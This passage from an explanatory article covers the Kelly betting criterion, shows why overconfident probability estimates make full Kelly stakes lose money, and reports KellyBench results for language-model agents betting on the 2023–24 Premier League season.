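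The rule is easier to use in terms of the break-even probability m = 1/(1 + b), the chance of winning at which the bet neither gains nor loses on average. It becomes

f* = (p − m)/(1 − m).

When the odds include no bookmaker's margin, m is also the market's probability.

### The market's distance from the truth, minus the bettor's

A real bettor doesn't know p and has to use an estimate q. The stake is then (q − m)/(1 − m), so a win multiplies the capital by q/m and a loss multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − m). The growth per bet is

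g = p ln(q/m) + (1 − p) ln((1 − q)/(1 − m)).

Write D(p‖q) for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the log-score penalty from earlier, which measures how far an estimate q is from the true chance p. The growth is the difference between two of these distances:

g = D(p‖m) − D(p‖q).

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for any number of outcomes. Capital grows only if the bettor's probability is closer to the truth than the market's, so correctly judging whether the market's probability is too high or too low isn't enough.

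For example, suppose fair odds imply a 60% chance that a team wins, the true chance is 65%, and a model estimates 75%. The model correctly puts the team's chance above 60%, but its distance from the truth is 0.0247 and the market's is only 0.0053, so the growth is 0.0053 − 0.0247 = −0.0194. The full Kelly stake, (0.75 − 0.60)/0.40 = 37.5% of capital, therefore shrinks the capital by about 1.9% a bet. Half that stake would grow it by about 0.4% a bet.

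The table shows the results for other estimates when the bettor always makes the full Kelly stake.

| Model's probability | Stake | Change in capital per bet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 8.3% on the other side | −1.5% |
| 60% | none | 0 |
| 62.5% | 6.25% | +0.4% |
| 65% (correct) | 12.5% | +0.5% |
| 70% | 25% | −0.05% |
| 75% | 37.5% | −1.9% |
| 80% | 50% | −5.4% |

A hedged estimate can also lose money. If the model gives the favourite a 55% chance when the true chance is 65%, the bettor backs the underdog and loses almost as much as with an estimate 10 points too high.

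Staking 37.5% loses money for most bettors, even though their average capital grows. Each dollar staked on the team returns $1.08 on average, so the average capital grows by 3.1% a bet. Bettors who start with $1,000 have an average of about $21,700 after 100 bets, but a few enormous winners account for that average. A bettor who wins 65 of the 100 bets, the typical number, ends up with $143, and only about 30% of bettors finish ahead.

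The worst case is a model giving a probability of 100%, because the rule then puts the entire capital on one bet, whatever the odds. Gemini 3.1 Pro was often wrong when it gave this probability, so a bettor who staked the full amount on its estimates would soon have gone broke.

### Why overbetting costs more than underbetting

When the bettor's advantage is small, the growth per bet is close to

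μf − σ²f²/2,

where μ is the average profit per dollar staked and σ² is the variance of that profit. The first term grows in proportion to the stake, but the second, the cost of volatility, grows with its square. The best stake is therefore μ/σ². A bettor who stakes c times this amount gets c(2 − c) times the best possible growth.

Thorp also gives the chance that the capital ever falls to half its starting value as (1/2)^(2/c − 1) when c is below 2.

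| Stake, as a multiple of the best one | Growth, as a share of the maximum | Chance of ever losing half the capital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 44% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 13% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 79% |
| 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 3 | −300% | 100% |

Betting half the best amount gives the same growth as betting one and a half times that amount, but the larger stake is far riskier. With bigger errors, growth also differs, because a bettor who stakes too little on a good bet still gains something, while there is no limit to how fast overbetting can shrink the capital. In the football example, the model estimated an edge of 15 points over the market when the true edge was 5, so the stake was three times the best amount.

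Errors in a model's estimates can remove all the growth even if they average out to zero. Suppose the true chance is always 65% and the market's estimate is always 60%, but the model estimates 60% half the time and 70% the other half. A bettor who follows the model makes no bet when it estimates 60%, and the stakes at 70% produce almost no growth. The correct estimate would have earned 0.5% a bet. With half stakes, the bettor would earn 0.5% on each bet made when the model estimates 70%.

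The blog post *Never Go Full Kelly* similarly argues, citing a model by the statisticians Baker and McHale, that uncertainty about a probability is a reason to bet less. But for any fixed stake, growth rises linearly with the true chance, so only the average of the possible chances matters. If the probabilities are calibrated for the bets a person takes, the full stake still gives the fastest growth. A smaller stake helped in the example above because events at a stated 70% happened only 65% of the time.

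Underestimated variance leads to overbetting as well. In a single yes/no bet, the probability fixes the variance, but an investment can have a correctly estimated average return and a badly underestimated spread. Suppose a fund earns 5% a year more than cash on average, with a standard deviation of 20%. The best stake is 0.05/0.20² = 1.25 times the investor's capital, which means borrowing a quarter of it. If a model puts the standard deviation at 10%, the stake becomes 5 times the capital. That is four times too much, and 4 × (2 − 4) = −8, so the investor loses eight times as fast as the best stake would have gained. The log growth is −0.25 a year, which is a loss of about 22% relative to cash. (This assumes that prices move smoothly and the investor can adjust the stake continuously. A sudden crash would do more damage.)

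### Staking a fraction and blending in the odds

Professional bettors usually stake a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount, often a half or a quarter. Thorp reports that most people strongly prefer half stakes once they have tried betting this way, since they give up a quarter of the growth but cut the chance of ever losing half their capital from 1/2 to 1/8.

Thorp also expects true edges to be smaller than estimated ones. An investor may have found a system by searching through old data until something seemed to work. Systems that do work attract other people's money, which moves prices and reduces the profit. Changes in the rules of a sport or in tax law can also weaken a system. The optimizer's curse makes this worse, because a bettor stakes most where the model disagrees most with the market.

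Betting half the Kelly stake allows for such errors. Capital grows at full Kelly stakes only if the true edge is more than about half the estimated edge, while at half stakes the true edge only has to be more than about a quarter of the estimate. In the football example the true edge was a third of the estimate, so full stakes lost money and half stakes made money.

Staking a fraction of the Kelly amount is also equivalent to changing the probability. The Kelly stake is (q − m)/(1 − m), so half of it is the full stake for someone whose estimate is halfway between q and m. A bettor who stakes half the Kelly amount on the model's 75% bets as if the chance were 67.5%. Fractional staking therefore blends the model's forecast with the market's, with the fraction as the weight on the model.

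Bill Benter, who used a computer model to bet on horse races in Hong Kong, used both methods. Grady and colleagues recount that he first combined the model's probabilities with those implied by the public's bets, then used the combined probabilities to calculate the Kelly amount and bet a fraction of it. Combining the probabilities corrected biases in the model and added information it lacked, and betting less than the full Kelly amount allowed for the remaining errors. Benter also limited the size of his bets because large ones moved the odds.

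Adjusting bet sizes cannot make a model profitable if it adds no information to the market's probability. If that probability is right, no bet is expected to grow the bankroll, and staking a smaller fraction of it only slows the losses.

The bookmaker's margin makes it much harder still to profit. With a margin of 5.3%, the break-even probability for the team in the example would be 63.2% instead of 60%. Even a bettor who knew that the true chance was 65% could stake only about 5% of their capital, which would grow by 0.07% a bet instead of 0.53%. Doubling it would take nearly 1,000 bets instead of about 130.

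### Calibration and stakes on real football odds

Shams (2025), in *Accuracy Without Profit*, compared Kelly stakes with flat ones using real Premier League odds. The forecasts came from conventional machine-learning programs, not language models. Shams trained them on past seasons and tested them on the next one, repeating this across the seasons from 2006 to 2021. A starting bankroll of $10,000 grew to $11,611 with flat bets of $100 and fell to $9,206 with Kelly stakes. The forecasts were mostly too confident, with an expected calibration error of 0.11.

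Overconfidence is a likely reason for the difference, but the comparison doesn't isolate it. A flat $100 was only about 1% of the capital, so the Kelly bettor also took much larger risks. Both results come from one sequence of matches, and a different order of wins and losses would have changed the Kelly result.

### One Premier League season, five agents

KellyBench, which the company General Reasoning published in April 2026, tests whether language models can do the whole job themselves. Grady and colleagues had each of five models play through the 2023–24 Premier League season five times. On each of 120 matchdays, the model received the fixtures and odds, wrote and ran its own code, and placed its bets. It could bet on either team to win, a draw, or more or fewer than 2.5 goals. Before the next matchday, it received the results and detailed player statistics. Its task was to maximise the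 long-run growth of its capital.

The agents in KellyBench calculated probabilities with statistical models they built, such as random forests and models of how many goals each team scores, rather than stating probabilities directly when asked. KellyBench therefore provides evidence about how well agents build and use forecasting programs, but little evidence about how well calibrated their stated probabilities are.

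No model made a profit on average. A positive number in the last column means the agent's probabilities had a worse log score than the market's on the bets it placed.

| Model | Mean return | Best run | Worst run | Bets per run | Log score minus market's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 115 | +0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 202 | +0.016 |
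| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 221 | +0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 360 | +0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 178 | +0.080 |

Only 3 of the 25 runs finished in profit, and 6 lost everything. Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026) covered an earlier version with eight systems. Grady and colleagues later increased the runs per model from three to five and dropped three systems, including Grok 4.20, that had trouble completing a season.

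The season's results were probably in the models' training data, so the agents were instructed to follow systematic rules rather than intuition. In one run, GPT-5.4's output mentioned that Burnley had lost 3–0 to Manchester City, but the agent still used its statistical model's recommendation. Grady and colleagues saw no sign that the agents exploited such knowledge, and doing so should have improved their performance.

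### Too much on the longshots

Grady and colleagues found that the agents systematically misjudged draws or longshots in 22 of the 25 runs. They don't publish calibration curves or say how often the errors occurred in each direction, but most of their examples show agents assigning too much probability to underdogs and home teams, not to favourites.

The clearest example comes from the opening match of one of Claude's runs, in which newly promoted Burnley hosted the champions, Manchester City.

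| Outcome | Claude's statistical model | Odds, with the margin removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Burnley win | 40.1% | 11.8% |
| Draw | 26.9% | 17.2% |
| Manchester City win | 33.0% | 71.0% |

Burnley's decimal odds were 8.0, so the break-even probability was 12.5%. The full Kelly stake for a 40.1% chance is (0.401 − 0.125)/0.875 = 31.5% of capital. Claude bet a quarter of the Kelly stake, which was £17 of its £220, on Burnley and put another £11 on a draw and on fewer than 2.5 goals. It lost all three bets.

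Claude's forecast was much less confident than the market's, giving all three outcomes fairly similar chances. The usual correction for overconfidence would barely have helped. Rescaling the three probabilities together with a slope of 0.6 would have lowered Burnley's chance only from 40% to 37%. Averaging with the market's probability would have lowered it to 26%, which is still much too high, but this would have roughly halved the stake.

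Other agents made similar mistakes. One of Kimi's statistical models relied on win rates over 30 years and predicted a 233% profit from betting on Sheffield United, who were bottom of the league. One of GLM-5's runs more than doubled its capital through lucky wins on longshots, then lost those gains by backing underdogs in the last 15 matchdays. In another GLM-5 run, home teams that the statistical model gave a 40% chance of winning won only about 30% of the time. GLM-5 noted this problem but never fixed it.

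Missing data explains some of these errors. Luton Town had no Premier League matches in the historical data, and Burnley and Sheffield United had none from the previous season. A statistical model with little data on a weak team tends to rate it as average, and the staking rule then treats the gap between the model's estimate and the market's as an advantage. In 22 runs, the agents had no general method for promoted teams. In one run, GLM-5 identified the problem with Luton and stopped betting on that team, but it kept betting on the other two.

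Many agents looked for bets with a high expected return, which probably made the longshot errors more expensive. An estimate 5 points too high makes a 10% longshot appear to return 50% on average, but a 70% favourite only 7%. An agent with equally large errors on both would therefore choose mostly longshots whose chances it had overestimated.

### What caused the losses

Grady and colleagues consider the agents' poor probabilities the main cause. By the growth formula, full Kelly stakes at fair odds would lose money at a rate roughly equal to the gap in log score. That would be about 8% of capital per bet for Kimi. GPT-5.4's gap of 0.016 would mean losing about 1.6% per bet, or 84% of capital over 115 bets, but it lost far less because its stakes were much smaller. Such a small gap in log score could also be due to chance, so the evidence that GPT-5.4 and Claude had worse probabilities than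 the market is weak.

The agents were also at a disadvantage because they didn't see that day's line-ups, while the odds were those offered just before kick-off, when bettors may already know the line-ups. Even so, the agents left much of their player data unused.

Bad staking turned many poor forecasts into severe losses. In 9 runs the agent used no principled way to size its bets, and in 7 it wrote code for Kelly stakes but never used it. Kimi bet 98% of its remaining capital on one match because of a garbled command. A Gemini run staked 38% of its capital across 13 bets on the second matchday.

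But using the Kelly code wouldn't necessarily have saved these agents, because the rule assumes the probabilities are right. GPT-5.4 did best with simple stakes, mostly fixed at 4% to 8% of capital. Claude's most profitable run shows how much limiting stakes can help. Through a programming mistake, its statistical model learned from the matches used to test it, and the test showed an absurd return of 9,858%. Claude still used quarter stakes, never bet more than 8% of its capital, and finished 21.5% ahead.

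The bookmaker's margin of about 5.3% could explain the average losses of the two best models even if their probabilities were accurate. A bettor with no advantage loses, on average, about 5% of the money it stakes. GPT-5.4 lost 7.9%, which is the expected loss on bets totalling 1.6 times its starting capital, and its 115 bets could easily have totalled more than that. The margin can't explain Kimi's loss of 89.6%, because Kimi would have had to stake about a quarter of its capital on every bet to lose that much from the margin alone.

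Agents had to place a bet every matchday, but this rule mattered very little because they could bet a penny. Penny bets on all 120 matchdays would have cost at most £1.20 out of £220. In one run, GPT-5.4 placed penny bets on 60% of matchdays after concluding that it couldn't beat the market.

Luck affected the results of individual runs. GPT-5.4's best and worst runs differed by 67 percentage points in the same season. When Grady and colleagues resampled Claude's daily returns, about a third of the simulated seasons were profitable. The season also had unusually few draws, 82 compared with an average of 97. Draws made up about 22% of matches, so a statistical model that put them at the historical 26% would have looked miscalibrated even if its estimate was reasonable beforehand.

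Two people also had a week each to build a betting model for the same season. One, who had two years' experience of modelling football, made 5.1% from 39 bets. The other, an AI researcher new to betting, lost 4.3%. Both did better than any language model's average. However, the first person's own probabilities implied a 38% chance of losing money, so the profit is weak evidence that a person could reliably beat the odds. A standard statistical method from 1997 lost 15.4%, which was better than three of the five language models.

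Claude seemed to do better when Grady and colleagues gave it the checklist that experts had used to grade the agents' strategies; its average return over three runs was −0.7%. Giving Claude more than 30 research papers on betting and forecasting did not improve its results. Nobody appears to have published KellyBench results for the models released since April 2026.
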